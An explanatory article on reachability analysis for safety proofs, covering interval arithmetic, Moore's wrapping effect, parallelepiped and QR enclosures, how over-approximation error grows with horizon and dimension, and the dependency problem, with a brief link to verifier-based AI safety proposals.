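# How over-approximation error grows with horizon and dimension in reachability analysis

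## Reachable sets and safety proofs by over-approximation

Reachability analysis is a method for proving that a system stays out of dangerous states. Given a mathematical model of the system, a range of starting conditions and a range of disturbances, a computer calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach. If that set contains no dangerous state, the system as modeled is safe. The idea grew out of model checking, a technique from the early 1980s for proving properties of digital circuits and other systems with finitely many states. In the 1990s researchers extended it to systems whose variables change continuously. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) surveys this work.

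The calculated set is nearly always larger than the true reachable set. The proof's usefulness depends on how much larger it is and how fast the excess grows as the analysis covers a longer horizon or more variables. This matters for AI safety proposals such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), in which a verifier would prove an AI system's behaviour safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its environment. Under the proposal, this model should over-approximate future effects where feasible. To approve a long plan before the system acted, the verifier would need sets that stay small over many steps and many variables.

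### States, horizons and reachable sets

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future disturbances, determines how the system evolves. A car on a straight road has a state of dimension two, consisting of its position and speed. A robot arm with twelve joints has a state of dimension 24, because each joint needs an angle and a turning speed. The horizon is how far ahead the analysis runs, in time or in steps.

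Suppose the car holds a steady speed, and its sensors show that it is between 0 and 1 metre along the road and travelling at between 10 and 11 metres per second. One second later, it has moved 10 to 11 metres, so its position is between 10 and 12 metres. Some combinations of position and speed within these ranges are impossible. For example, a car at 12 metres must have started at 1 metre and driven at 11 metres per second, so its speed cannot be 10. The reachable set at one second contains only the possible (position, speed) pairs, which fill a parallelogram with corners (10, 10), (11, 10), (12, 11) and (11, 11).

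Althoff and colleagues give the general definition for a system ẋ = f(x, w), where x is the state, w is the disturbance and f gives the rate of change. The reachable set at time t contains every state that some trajectory reaches at time t, from any start in the initial set X₀ and under any disturbance that stays within a permitted set W. The reachable set over a period is the union of the reachable sets at every time in that period. The union matters in practice because sets computed only at separate times can miss states the system passes through. For example, the car is between 10 and 12 metres at one second and between 20 and 23 metres at two seconds, so neither set contains a crossing at 15 metres, although the car drives over it on every possible trajectory.

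Exact reachable sets can be computed only in special cases. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out that finding one by brute force would take infinitely many simulations. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that for systems that switch between several laws of motion and have three or more variables, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system reaches a given state, even if each law is just a constant velocity. A large but finite number of simulations is not conclusive either. They have encountered realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

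### What an over-approximation proves

An over-approximation is a computed set that certainly contains the reachable set and usually other states too. For the car at one second, one over-approximation is the rectangle of all positions from 10 to 12 and all speeds from 10 to 11. It has twice the area of the parallelogram.

Let R be the reachable set, R̂ an over-approximation that contains every state in R, and U the set of unsafe states. If R̂ and U share no states, then neither do R and U, so no trajectory of the model can enter U. This proves safety for infinitely many trajectories at once, however crude R̂ is. For a system that moves in steps, the check has to succeed at every step up to the horizon, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out. The proof applies only to the model, so a real car may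 still crash if it can do something the model leaves out.

When R̂ intersects U, the analysis is inconclusive. Suppose a car is unsafe if it is past 11.5 metres and slower than 10.2 metres per second. No car in the example can reach such a state, since one driving at less than 10.2 metres per second gets no further than 11.2 metres. But the rectangle contains the point (12, 10), so the check fails. Now suppose instead that a car is unsafe if it is past 11.5 metres and faster than 10.8 metres per second. A car that starts at 1 metre and drives at 10.9 metres per second reaches 11.9 metres, so this unsafe set is reachable. The rectangle intersects the unsafe set in both cases, so the rectangle alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

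*Power System CBFs* (2026), a paper on electricity grid control, describes such certificates as "sound and one-sided". Chen and Sankaranarayanan illustrate this with two versions of an automatic insulin pump, each analysed over 24 hours. For one version, the computed set proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl. For the other, it does not prove that bound, so the pump may be dangerous or the set may just be too big. Proving that a system is unsafe requires a different method, such as searching for a trajectory that ends in an unsafe state or computing an under-approximation, a set that contains only states the system can reach.

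### Arithmetic on intervals and sets

The simplest way to compute with uncertain quantities is to replace each number with an interval. Interval arithmetic computes the result of each operation from the endpoints. The examples use the intervals [−1, 2] and [2, 4].

| Operation | Rule for [a, b] and [c, d] | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | [a + c, b + d] | [1, 6] |
| Subtraction | [a − d, b − c] | [−5, 0] |
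| Multiplication | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc, bd | [−4, 8] |
| Division | [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided [c, d] does not contain 0 | [−1/2, 1] |

The interval that the rule gives contains the result of the operation for every choice of numbers from the two intervals. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (Daumas, Lester and Muñoz, 2007) calls this the inclusion property and proves it for all four operations in a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The property extends to whole formulas, and it holds under rounding if the computer rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up. Revol (2017), in *Introduction to the IEEE 1788-2015 Standard for Interval Arithmetic*, calls the guarantee that the result encloses the exact value the most precious feature of the arithmetic. The guarantee is one-sided here too. If a quantity has to stay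 above zero and the calculation returns [−1, 1], the calculation shows neither that the quantity stays above zero nor that it fails to.

A box is a set given by one interval for each variable, such as the rectangle in the car example, so storing it takes two numbers per dimension. The linear map of a set X by a matrix M, written MX, is the set of all points Mx with x in X. For the car, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) adds speed to position and leaves speed unchanged, which turns the starting box into the parallelogram. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B is the set of all sums of a point from A and a point from B, and it is used to account for disturbances. If gusts of wind can change the car's speed by up to 0.1 metres per second at the end of each second, the possible changes form a short vertical segment, and adding this segment to every point of the parallelogram produces a hexagon.

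The Minkowski sum of two boxes is a box, but the image of a box under a linear map usually isn't, as the parallelogram shows. Much reachability research has looked for shapes for which both operations are exact and fast to compute.

### The propagation loop

Most of the methods at issue follow the set forward one step at a time. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, a paper on simplifying sets, give a stripped-down version for a system that moves in discrete steps, x_k = f(x_{k−1}):

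1. Linearise. Pick a point in the current set and replace f by its tangent there, whose slopes form a matrix M.
2. Bound the error. Find a set E that contains every difference between f and the tangent over the current set.
3. Map the set forward by M.
4. Add E, and any disturbance, by Minkowski sum.
5. Simplify. Enclose the result in a set with a shorter description, and return to the first step until the horizon.

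The recurrence is X_k = reduce(MX_{k−1} ⊕ E), where E includes the constant part of the tangent. The union of all the X_k is the over-approximation.

The second step makes the method valid for nonlinear systems. For example, air drag might reduce the car's speed from v to v − 0.01v² each second. At v = 10.5 the tangent has slope 0.79. The true curve lies below it by exactly 0.01(v − 10.5)², which is at most 0.0025 for speeds between 10 and 11. The tangent together with the error interval [−0.0025, 0] therefore gives new speeds from 9 to 9.7925, which is negligibly wider than the true range of 9 to 9.79. If the speed had been uncertain by 4 metres per second instead of 1, the error interval would have been [−0.04, 0], sixteen times as wide. The bound on the linearisation error grows with the square of the set's width, so a set that is already too large leads to more error on the next pass.

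The fifth step simplifies the set to reduce computing time. Every gust adds another pair of edges to the car's hexagon, and in the version without drag the exact set after ten seconds is a polygon with 24 edges. The description grows similarly in higher dimensions, and the computing time for the whole run grows with the square of the number of time steps. If the set is simplified at each time step, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

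For a system in continuous time, the sets must also cover the moments between steps. For linear systems, Althoff and colleagues describe a scheme that first encloses the initial set, its image one step later and everything in between, then adds a margin of the order of the step length τ. Later steps each add a smaller margin, of order τ². Without simplification, the distance between the computed and the true set shrinks at least in proportion to τ, so short enough steps can achieve any desired accuracy. With simplification at every step, this guarantee no longer holds, and shorter steps generally stop helping.

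Excess can therefore enter the loop in several places. The error set E adds some because it allows any error within its bounds at any state, whereas the real error at each state is a single value. Computing E by interval arithmetic can widen it further through the dependency problem, since the arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate unknown. The margins for time between steps add more excess, and rounding usually adds very little. Simplification adds the parts of the new shape that lie outside the old one, and repeating it produces the wrapping effect. The linear map adds no excess if the chosen shape allows it to be exact, but it carries earlier excess forward and stretches it wherever the dynamics stretch.

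### True growth and excess growth

A computed set can widen from step to step even when the method is good. After ten seconds, the car without drag or wind may be anywhere from 100 to 111 metres along the road, a range eleven times as wide as at the start. With the gusts, the range is 95.5 to 115.5 metres. The car can reach each of these positions from some start under some sequence of gusts. The system itself causes this widening, called true growth, and no method of computation can remove it. Only better sensors, less wind or a controller that corrects the car's position would reduce it.

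Excess growth is the widening that the method adds. It can be seen in isolation with a controller that each second replaces two tracking errors e and s with (e + s)/2 and (s − e)/2, where both errors start between −1 and 1. The true set rotates and shrinks, and after ten steps both errors lie within 1/32 of zero. Suppose the method instead encloses the set in a box at each step. Half the sum of two numbers between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1, and so is half their difference, so the box never changes. True growth is negative here, but after ten steps the method has made the box 32 times too wide in each direction.

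Over-approximation error persists because each computed set is the starting set for the next step. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) explains that the method picks up solutions that did not come from the original initial set, and must enclose those as well from then on to remain valid. It cannot discard them because it does not track which states are reachable from the original set.

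The excess usually cannot be determined from the result alone, because the true reachable set is unknown. Simulated trajectories lie inside the true set, so the gap between their spread and the computed set is an upper limit on the excess. In a system where rare disturbances matter, this limit can be far larger than the actual excess.

A vacuous bound is an over-approximation that is correct but too large to show that the unsafe states are avoided. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on which states are unsafe. The box from −1 to 1 proves safety for all time if the controller's errors become dangerous at 1.5, but not if they become dangerous at 0.5, even though the true errors after ten steps are sixteen times smaller than that. In bad cases the set grows too large to prove any useful safety property. Neher and colleagues warn that a method may break down altogether once the accumulated set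 is too large for it to compute a tight enough enclosure of the next step. Krsmanović and colleagues saw some runs on standard nonlinear test problems end this way, when established methods of simplifying the set led to what they call a set explosion.

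## The wrapping effect and growth with the number of steps

Ramon Moore, the founder of interval analysis, described the wrapping effect in 1965. It is the excess that builds up when sets are repeatedly enclosed. His example of a rotating square is still the standard introduction. It can be worked out by hand, and the same calculation extends to linear systems of any dimension.

### Moore's rotating square

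The system rotates every point of the plane around the origin at one radian per unit of time. Neher and colleagues start it from the square [0, 0.1] × [1, 1.1]. At any later time, the true reachable set is the same square rotated about the origin. It never grows, and it returns to its starting position after one revolution.

Suppose a method encloses this set in an upright box at each step, and each step turns the plane by an angle h. A square of side w, turned by h, fits into an upright box of side (|cos h| + |sin h|)w. The method keeps only this box, so the next step turns a larger square and needs a still larger box. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) derives the same factor for rotations in the plane. Multiplying this factor over the steps of a full revolution gives the following growth.

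| Turn per step | Factor per step | Steps per revolution | Factor per revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 45° | 1.414 | 8 | 16 |
| 10° | 1.158 | 36 | about 199 |
| 1° | 1.0173 | 360 | about 480 |
| limit of ever shorter steps | about 1 + h | unlimited | e^(2π), about 535 |

With 45-degree steps, the 0.1-wide square becomes a box 1.6 wide after one revolution, which is more than the distance from its centre to the origin. Shorter steps make the result worse because the method wraps the set more often, although they usually make a numerical calculation more accurate. The width also grows exponentially with time. In the limit of short steps, it grows by a factor of about 287,000 over two revolutions and about 2 × 10²⁷ over ten.

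The 90-degree row shows that the excess comes from the mismatch between the set and the box. After a quarter turn the square is upright again, so the box fits it exactly. Using quarter-turn steps is little help in practice, because the analysis also has to cover the times between steps, and most nonlinear systems need much shorter steps to keep the linearisation error small.

### Growth with |T| instead of T

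The same reasoning applies to any linear system x_k = Tx_{k−1}. The i-th variable of the new state is T_i1 x_1 + … + T_in x_n. If each x_j ranges over an interval of width w_j, independently of the others, this sum ranges over an interval of width |T_i1| w_1 + … + |T_in| w_n. The coefficients appear as absolute values because multiplying an interval by −1 does not change its width. Let |T| be the matrix of absolute values of the entries of T. One step then turns the vector of widths w into |T|w, and k steps turn it into |T|^k w.

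The smallest box around the true set after k steps has widths |T^k| w. Computing |T^k| involves multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. This cancellation cannot happen in |T|^k because the absolute values are taken first.

Eigenvalues determine how fast the two expressions grow. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. Rotations have complex eigenvalues, whose absolute value is the stretch that accompanies the turn. The spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, is the long-run growth factor per step. The true set therefore grows at the rate ρ(T) and the boxes at the rate ρ(|T|), which is never smaller. Neher and colleagues call growth at the rate ρ(T) the natural error growth of the problem.

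If T has no negative entries, ρ(T) and ρ(|T|) are equal. The car without drag is one example, and propagating boxes for it gives the tightest possible box at every step. In the earlier example of a controller that combines two tracking errors, T has a negative entry. There ρ(T) is about 0.71 but ρ(|T|) is exactly 1, so the box never shrank.

The gap can be much wider. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) examines a digital filter whose output is 1.8 times the previous one, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a small multiple of the three latest inputs. The inputs vary between 9.95 and 10.05. In a simulation with random inputs, the output settles near 14. The filter's matrix T has a spectral radius of about 0.95, so the effect of the starting values dies out. But ρ(|T|) is about 2.2, and the computed interval for the output grows from 0.1 wide at the first step to 117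 at the tenth and about 10³³ at the hundredth.

Revol also tests a remedy for this filter that needs little computation. The computer first calculates T^k as an ordinary matrix of numbers, so that the cancellation happens before any intervals are introduced, and then advances k steps at a time. By direct calculation, ρ(|T¹⁰|) is about 0.78, so ten steps are enough here. The remedy works because the filter applies the same known matrix at every step. In a nonlinear system, the slopes depend on the state and change along the way, so a long jump brings a larger linearisation error.

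### How dimension enters

In the plane, a rotation can widen a box by a factor of at most √2 per step. In higher dimensions the factor can be larger, because each new variable can depend on every old one. The following example is the author's own calculation.

A Hadamard matrix H is a square matrix of entries +1 and −1 whose rows are perpendicular. Symmetric ones exist for every size n that is a power of two, and they satisfy H² = nI, where I is the identity matrix. Let T = H/√n. Then T² = I, so any initial set returns exactly to itself every two steps. A cube becomes a turned copy of itself at odd steps and is the original cube at even steps. But each row of |T| has n entries of 1/√n, which sum to √n, so the box around the cube widens by a factor of √n at each step. With n = 64, the box widens by a factor of 8 per step, so in each of the 64 directions it is 64 times too wide after two steps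 and about a billion times too wide after ten.

This is the worst case among linear maps that preserve all lengths because, as Revol notes, the absolute values in a row of such a matrix cannot sum to more than √n. Rotations chosen at random in many dimensions come close to it, with a typical row sum of about 0.8√n, or 6.4 for n = 64. A rotation that mixes only two of the 64 variables widens the box by a factor of at most √2. The growth depends on how many variables influence each other in one step, and this number can stay small in a large system.

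The same holds in continuous time. If a method takes very short steps on a system ẋ = Ax, the widths of its boxes grow at a rate given by the largest eigenvalue of a modified matrix, which keeps the diagonal of A and replaces every other entry by its absolute value. If each variable damps itself at rate a and responds to m others with strength c, this rate is mc − a, so the boxes shrink only if each variable's damping exceeds the combined strength of its couplings. The true system may be stable with much weaker damping when the couplings partly cancel.

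Excess volume also grows faster in higher dimensions. Neumaier shows that if the error bounds grow by a factor q per step, the volume of the box in n dimensions grows by qⁿ. For the robot arm with a 24-dimensional state, a q of 1.1 makes the volume almost ten times larger at each step. Many mechanical systems without friction preserve volume exactly, so any growth in the box's volume is excess for these systems. Volume matters for methods that cut the box into pieces, though whether a box touches the unsafe states depends more on its widths.

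### Enclosures that turn with the set

The obvious response to Moore's example is to let the box rotate. A linear map turns a box into a parallelepiped, the many-dimensional version of a parallelogram, so the parallelepiped method uses parallelepipeds as enclosures. It stores each one as the set of points c + Ar, where c is the centre, A is a matrix and r ranges over a box. To apply T, it replaces c by Tc and A by TA and leaves the box for r unchanged, which adds no excess.

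Each step also produces a small new error, from rounding and from cutting off the series that approximates the solution. To fit this error into the parallelepiped, the method multiplies it by the inverse of A and enlarges the box for r to contain the result. This wraps only the new error, not the whole set. Suppose Moore's square turns in 1-degree steps and each step adds an error 10⁻¹⁰ wide. Each error widens the enclosure by at most √2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a full revolution adds at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the upright boxes grew by a factor of 480 over the same revolution.

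The method fails when the eigenvalues of T differ in size. Neumaier gives a matrix with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7), whose eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so each step doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another. For this matrix ρ(|T|) is 10, so an upright box widens about tenfold per step while the true set only doubles. From a starting interval 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ wide, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, the box is useless after about 15 steps, although the true states are still within 0.002 of the equilibrium after 35 steps.

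A parallelogram that follows this matrix gets longer and thinner. The new error at each step has some extent in every direction, and a thin parallelogram can contain it only by becoming much longer. After k steps, the inverse of A magnifies an error across the parallelogram's width by roughly 2^k, and A then stretches the result by another factor of 2^k along its length. The error therefore grows by roughly 4^k, when it should have grown by at most 2^k. The ratio of A's largest stretch to its smallest is about 46 × 4^k, which passes 10¹⁶ after about 24 steps. Standard arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so at that point rounding can make A indistinguishable from a matrix that has no inverse.

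Most systems have eigenvalues of different sizes. Neher and colleagues accordingly describe breakdown of the parallelepiped method as the rule rather than the exception.

Rudolf Lohner's QR method, from his 1988 thesis, avoids the needle by enclosing the parallelepiped at each step in a box with rotated axes. The first axis runs along the parallelepiped's longest edge, so a long thin set gets a long thin box whose axes are still perpendicular. To find the axes, the computer factors the matrix TQ_{k−1} into Q_k R_k, where the columns of Q_k are the new axes and R_k has only zeros below its diagonal. Inverting Q_k only requires swapping its rows and columns, and the inverse never magnifies errors the way the inverse of a needle's matrix does.

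In the rotated axes, each step multiplies the widths of the accumulated error by |R_k|. Taking absolute values enlarges the error less here than it did with |T|, because R_k is triangular. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so taking absolute values does not change their size. In Moore's example, R_k is the identity matrix up to signs, so the square does not grow.

Nedialkov and Jackson, in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, turned this observation into a theory by treating wrapping as a problem of numerical stability, which can be determined from eigenvalues. Earlier work had treated it as a geometric problem of finding shapes that fit. Their summary of the results, *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's* (2001), points out that Lohner's sequence of factorisations is the same calculation as a standard algorithm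 for finding the eigenvalues of T. If the eigenvalues all differ in magnitude, ρ(|R_k|) tends to ρ(T), so the guaranteed error bound is not much larger than the error of a non-rigorous solver with the same step size.

Eigenvalues of equal magnitude, which occur whenever the system oscillates, are harder to analyse. If an oscillating pair dominates, ρ(|R_k|) is at least ρ(T), and ρ(R_k) keeps fluctuating. Nedialkov and Jackson give examples, but no theorem, to support the claim that the method still performs well in such cases.

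Lohner's method re-computes its axes at every step, which is essential. Revol compares it with variants that need less computation because they choose one set of rotated axes at the start and keep it. The bounds for both contain a number that measures how far the eigenvectors of T, the directions it leaves unchanged, are from being perpendicular. In Lohner's bound this number multiplies the growth from the initial set once. In the bound for fixed axes it enters again at every step, so its effect grows exponentially with the horizon. In d dimensions, each step of Lohner's method takes on the order of d³ operations, against d² for the fixed-axes variants, or roughly a billion operations instead of a million at d = 1,000.

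### Where the QR method stops working

The stability theory covers linear systems with a constant matrix. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, report that they tried and failed to extend their analysis to nonlinear and time-varying systems. They consider the QR method the most successful general scheme so far, but cite an example by Wolfgang Kühn in which it fails badly. They study an alternative by Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino that keeps the parallelepiped and blunts it when it gets too sharp. On linear systems with eigenvalues of different sizes, they find that excess spreads in much the same way under both methods.

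Neumaier reports two tests that show the range of outcomes. Lohner ran both with AWA, his implementation of the QR method. On the first system, which was linear and stable, AWA's enclosure settled at a width of a few times 10⁻¹⁴ and stayed there until the run ended at time 1,000. The second system was nonlinear, with two variables and bounded orbits. Neighbouring trajectories separate quickly near its unstable equilibrium, then come together again on the rest of the orbit.

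Lohner started AWA from exactly known points, so all of the enclosure's width came from the computation. When the starting point was 2⁻⁸ from the equilibrium, the enclosure stayed accurate to 0.01 for about 20 periods. When it was 2⁻¹⁶ away, the same accuracy lasted about one period, because the orbit passes much closer to the equilibrium and stretches the set more each time. Both runs broke down soon afterwards. A method that follows the true stretching also stretches its own errors, and here AWA could not undo that when the trajectories converged again.

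Excess can also grow exponentially in one dimension, where wrapping is impossible because every connected set is an interval and so fits a box exactly. Nedialkov and Jackson show that the standard method can diverge on ẏ = λy with λ negative, even though all solutions decay to zero. The divergence comes from an interval that the method adds at every step to bound the discarded part of the series. The width of this interval is proportional to the current width of the enclosure. For the second-order version, their condition gives a maximum step of 1.24/|λ|, whereas an ordinary solver of the same kind remains stable up to 2/|λ|. If one variable of a system settles within a millisecond, the method must take steps of about a millisecond throughout, so covering an hour of the system's behavior takes around three million steps. Nedialkov and Jackson propose a different formula with a much smaller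 error term, which permits longer steps.

### The horizon that a given precision allows

All these cases fit one recursion. Let w be the width of the enclosure, K the factor by which one step multiplies it, and e the error that each step adds. The new width is then at most

w' = Kw + e.

K combines true growth and excess growth. With upright boxes and a suitable measure of width it can be as low as ρ(|T|), and with a perfect method it would reflect true growth alone. Neumaier (1993), in *Global, rigorous and realistic bounds for the solution of dissipative differential equations*, proves an inequality of this form for the distance between a true trajectory and a step-by-step approximation. Applying the recursion k times gives

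w_k = K^k w_0 + e(K^k − 1)/(K − 1).

For K below 1, as in contracting systems, the width stays bounded. For K equal to 1, it grows by e per step, so long horizons are still practical. For K above 1, both terms grow exponentially. If we ignore e, the width reaches a limit W after log(W/w_0)/log K steps, so reducing the starting width w_0 increases the number of steps only logarithmically.

| Growth factor K | Steps for the width to grow from 10⁻⁶ to 1 | Extra steps from ten times the precision |
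|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1,388 | 231 |
| 1.1 | 145 | 24 |
| 1.41 (upright boxes, 45-degree rotation) | 40 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 8 (upright boxes, Hadamard example, n = 64) | 7 | 1 |

At K = 1.1, measuring the initial state ten times more accurately extends the horizon from 145 steps to 169, and another tenfold improvement extends it to 193. A horizon of 1,000 steps would require knowing the initial state to about 41 decimal places. Reducing K from 1.1 to 1.01 has a much larger effect, making the horizon almost ten times longer at the same precision.

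Neumaier limits how large the error's growth factor per step, K, can be for a given horizon. If the horizon is T steps, the error starts at δ and the largest acceptable error is e_max, then log K can be at most log(e_max/δ)/(T − 1). With rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ and an acceptable error of 1, K can be up to about 1.04 over 1,000 steps, but only about 1.00004 over a million.

Errors added at each step shorten the horizon further. If each step at K = 1.1 adds an error as large as the initial one, 10⁻⁶, the width reaches 1 after about 120 steps instead of 145. Even from an exactly known starting point, rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ per step grow to 1 within about 360 steps. Computing with more digits extends this limit by 24 steps per digit, but it cannot make a sensor reading more precise. Where the initial uncertainty is physical, the horizon in the table is therefore a hard limit for that K.

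In a nonlinear system, the linearisation error grows with the square of the width, so the recursion becomes w' = Kw + cw² + e for some constant c. While w is tiny, the squared term is negligible and the growth is exponential. Once cw is comparable to K, the squared term makes the width grow much faster. The bounds can therefore stay tight for a hundred steps and become too wide to be useful a few steps later. With K = 1.1, c = 1 and no added error, a width of 1 becomes 2.1, then 6.7, 53 and 2,800, and it reaches eight million at the fifth step.

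### Enclosing any fixed horizon

Error growth from wrapping does not in itself limit the horizon. Eijgenraam (1981), in *The Solution of Initial Value Problems Using Interval Arithmetic*, studied a method that encloses the set in linearly transformed boxes. He proved that, under certain conditions, the method reaches a prescribed time, and he bounded the excess in terms of the size of the initial set, the largest step and the time elapsed. Fazal and Neumaier credit him with the first rigorous analysis of overestimation for an algorithm of this kind. The method can enclose the trajectories over an arbitrarily long time, according to Neumaier's summary of the result, provided that they exist for that long and the initial set is small enough.

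The permitted size of the initial set depends on the horizon, which must be chosen first. By the recursion, with K above 1, that size shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows, so for an initial set of a given size, the theorem gives no guarantee beyond some horizon. Eijgenraam also showed that his bound must contain a term proportional to the square of the initial set's diameter. This term is small for very small sets and large for wide ones, for the same reason as the term cw² above.

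The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. This is a substantial assumption because, with a fixed number of digits, the initial set cannot usefully be smaller than the rounding error. Eijgenraam discusses rounding errors separately, and Neumaier says it would be desirable to extend the theorem to include them.

A result of this type shows that small enough sets and steps exist, but a program also has to find them. According to Zhang and Yap (2025) in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, existing validated algorithms are only partially correct, meaning that any answer they return is right, but nobody has proved that they always return one. Zhang and Yap give an algorithm with such a proof, which they describe as the first for problems of this generality. Given a differential equation, an initial box B₀, a horizon and a target width, it returns a box B₀* inside B₀ and a final box narrower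 than the target, such that every trajectory from B₀* ends in the final box. Unlike AWA, it does not require the user to choose step sizes or other settings.

The algorithm uses logarithmic norms instead of Lohner's rotating axes. These norms bound the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, and a negative bound means that the trajectories converge. Where the bound is not negative, a change of variables can sometimes make it negative or at least lower it.

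The proof that the algorithm halts requires every trajectory from B₀ to exist up to the horizon. Some differential equations have solutions that diverge to infinity in finite time, and Zhang and Yap know of no general procedure for checking this requirement in advance. Like Eijgenraam, they reason with exact real numbers, but they expect an implementation can be made fully rigorous because their methods need only interval bounds.

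The guarantee also applies only to B₀*, not to all of B₀. If the true set is wider than the target at the end of the horizon, no algorithm could meet the target for the whole of B₀, so this one shrinks the initial box to B₀*. A single starting point needs no shrinking, but a safety proof has to cover every allowed start, so the user would have to run the algorithm again on the rest of B₀, one small box at a time. The number of boxes needed depends on the dimension.

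## The dependency problem and the cost of splitting in many dimensions

While wrapping adds excess from one step to the next, the dependency problem adds it within a single formula, because interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable as a separate unknown. Splitting the set into smaller pieces and analysing each one separately can make this excess as small as desired, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension.

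### Formulas that contain a variable twice

Suppose x lies between 1 and 2. The difference x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [1 − 2, 2 − 1] = [−1, 1], because it allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 2. Neher and colleagues give a less obvious example, x/(1 + x). Dividing [1, 2] by [2, 3] gives [1/3, 1], but the lower endpoint requires x to be 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator. The true range is [1/2, 2/3], so the computed interval is four times too wide.

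Rewriting x/(1 + x) as 1 − 1/(1 + x) removes the excess in this case. Interval arithmetic then gives 1 − [1/3, 1/2] = [1/2, 2/3], which is exact. The rewritten formula contains x only once, and Kreinovich, Longpré and Buckley, in *Are There Efficient Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Straightforward Interval Computations To Be Exact?*, note that interval arithmetic is always exact for such formulas.

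Most formulas have no single-use version. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and colleagues, in *Computing the Cube of an Interval Matrix Is NP-Hard*, show how quickly rewriting can fail for a system that multiplies its state by the same matrix A at every step, when some entries of A are known only to within an interval. The matrix for two steps is A². Its entry in row i and column j contains a_ij twice, in the terms a_ii a_ij and a_ij a_jj, which combine into a_ij(a_ii + a_jj). Every entry of A² has a single-use form of this kind, so interval arithmetic can compute each entry's range exactly.

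For three steps this no longer works. Take the matrix A with rows (1, a) and (1, −1), where a lies between 0 and 1. The upper right entry of A³ is a + a², which ranges from 0 to 2, but multiplying the interval matrices one after another gives [−1, 3]. The result can also depend on the order of multiplication. The upper left entry is [1, 2], which is exact, when computed as A·A², but [0, 3] when computed as A²·A.

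Long reachability calculations contain far more repetition than this. If the formula for one step contains its input twice, the formula for k steps contains the initial state 2^k times.

### Wrapping and cancellation as forms of dependence

Neumaier distinguishes three sources of excess. Wrapping comes from long chains of nested operations on a limited number of variables. Cancellation comes from sums and differences that are much smaller than their terms. The true variations offset each other, but the interval widths add up. Dependence comes from any repeated occurrence of a variable, even without cancellation or deep nesting, so wrapping and cancellation are special cases of it.

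Moore's rotating square shows why wrapping belongs in this group. Within one step, the formula for each new coordinate contains each old coordinate once, so the new box is the tightest possible. The next step combines the two new coordinates as if they were independent, although both depend on the same two old ones. Neher and colleagues use the terms more narrowly, treating dependence and wrapping as separate sources of error and attributing the excess around a rotated square to wrapping alone.

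Under Neumaier's definition, a method that tracks shared variables through every step should reduce every kind of excess. Affine arithmetic tracks them for linear terms by writing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1, with related quantities sharing symbols. If x = 1.5 + 0.5ε, then x − x is exactly 0.

Multiplying affine forms produces products of symbols, which affine arithmetic replaces with a new independent symbol. This can give wider bounds than interval arithmetic. In *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, Rump and Kashiwagi give the example of x between 1 and 3, where affine arithmetic gives [−1, 9] for x · x and interval arithmetic gives the correct [1, 9]. Calculating 1/x² from the affine result then fails with a division by zero. Their remedy is to carry an ordinary interval alongside each affine form. In a million random tests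 with ten symbols, the standard formula made the new symbol's coefficient 7.5 times larger than necessary on average, compared with 3.7 times for the best of their fast alternatives. They consider the practical benefit of a smaller coefficient limited, because the linear terms usually dominate. Taylor models extend affine arithmetic by also keeping terms of higher degree.

### Centred forms and approximation order

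A centred form is a cheaper way to reduce dependence. It starts from the value at the centre c of the interval and adds the largest possible change on either side:

f(x) ∈ f(c) + D · (x − c),

where D is an interval that contains the slope of f at every point of the input interval. With several variables, there is one such term for each variable.

For x/(1 + x) on [1, 2], the value at the centre, 1.5, is 0.6. The slope is 1/(1 + x)², which lies between 1/9 and 1/4. The centred form gives 0.6 + [1/9, 1/4] · [−0.5, 0.5] = [0.475, 0.725]. Its excess width is 0.083, compared with 0.5 for direct interval evaluation. The advantage grows as the interval around 1.5 shrinks.

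| Width of the input interval | True width of the range | Excess, direct evaluation | Excess, centred form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0048 | 0.0000064 |

Direct evaluation gives a result four times too wide in every row. The centred form's excess width falls from 50% of the true width to 4% and then 0.4%. This excess comes from multiplying the uncertainty about the slope by the distance from the centre, and both shrink in proportion to the width of the interval.

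Neumaier makes this precise by defining approximation order. A method has order s if, on every box of width ε within some fixed region, its excess is at most Cεˢ. The constant C may depend on the function and the region, but not on ε or the position of the box. Apart from near-singular cases, direct interval evaluation has order 1 and centred forms have order 2.

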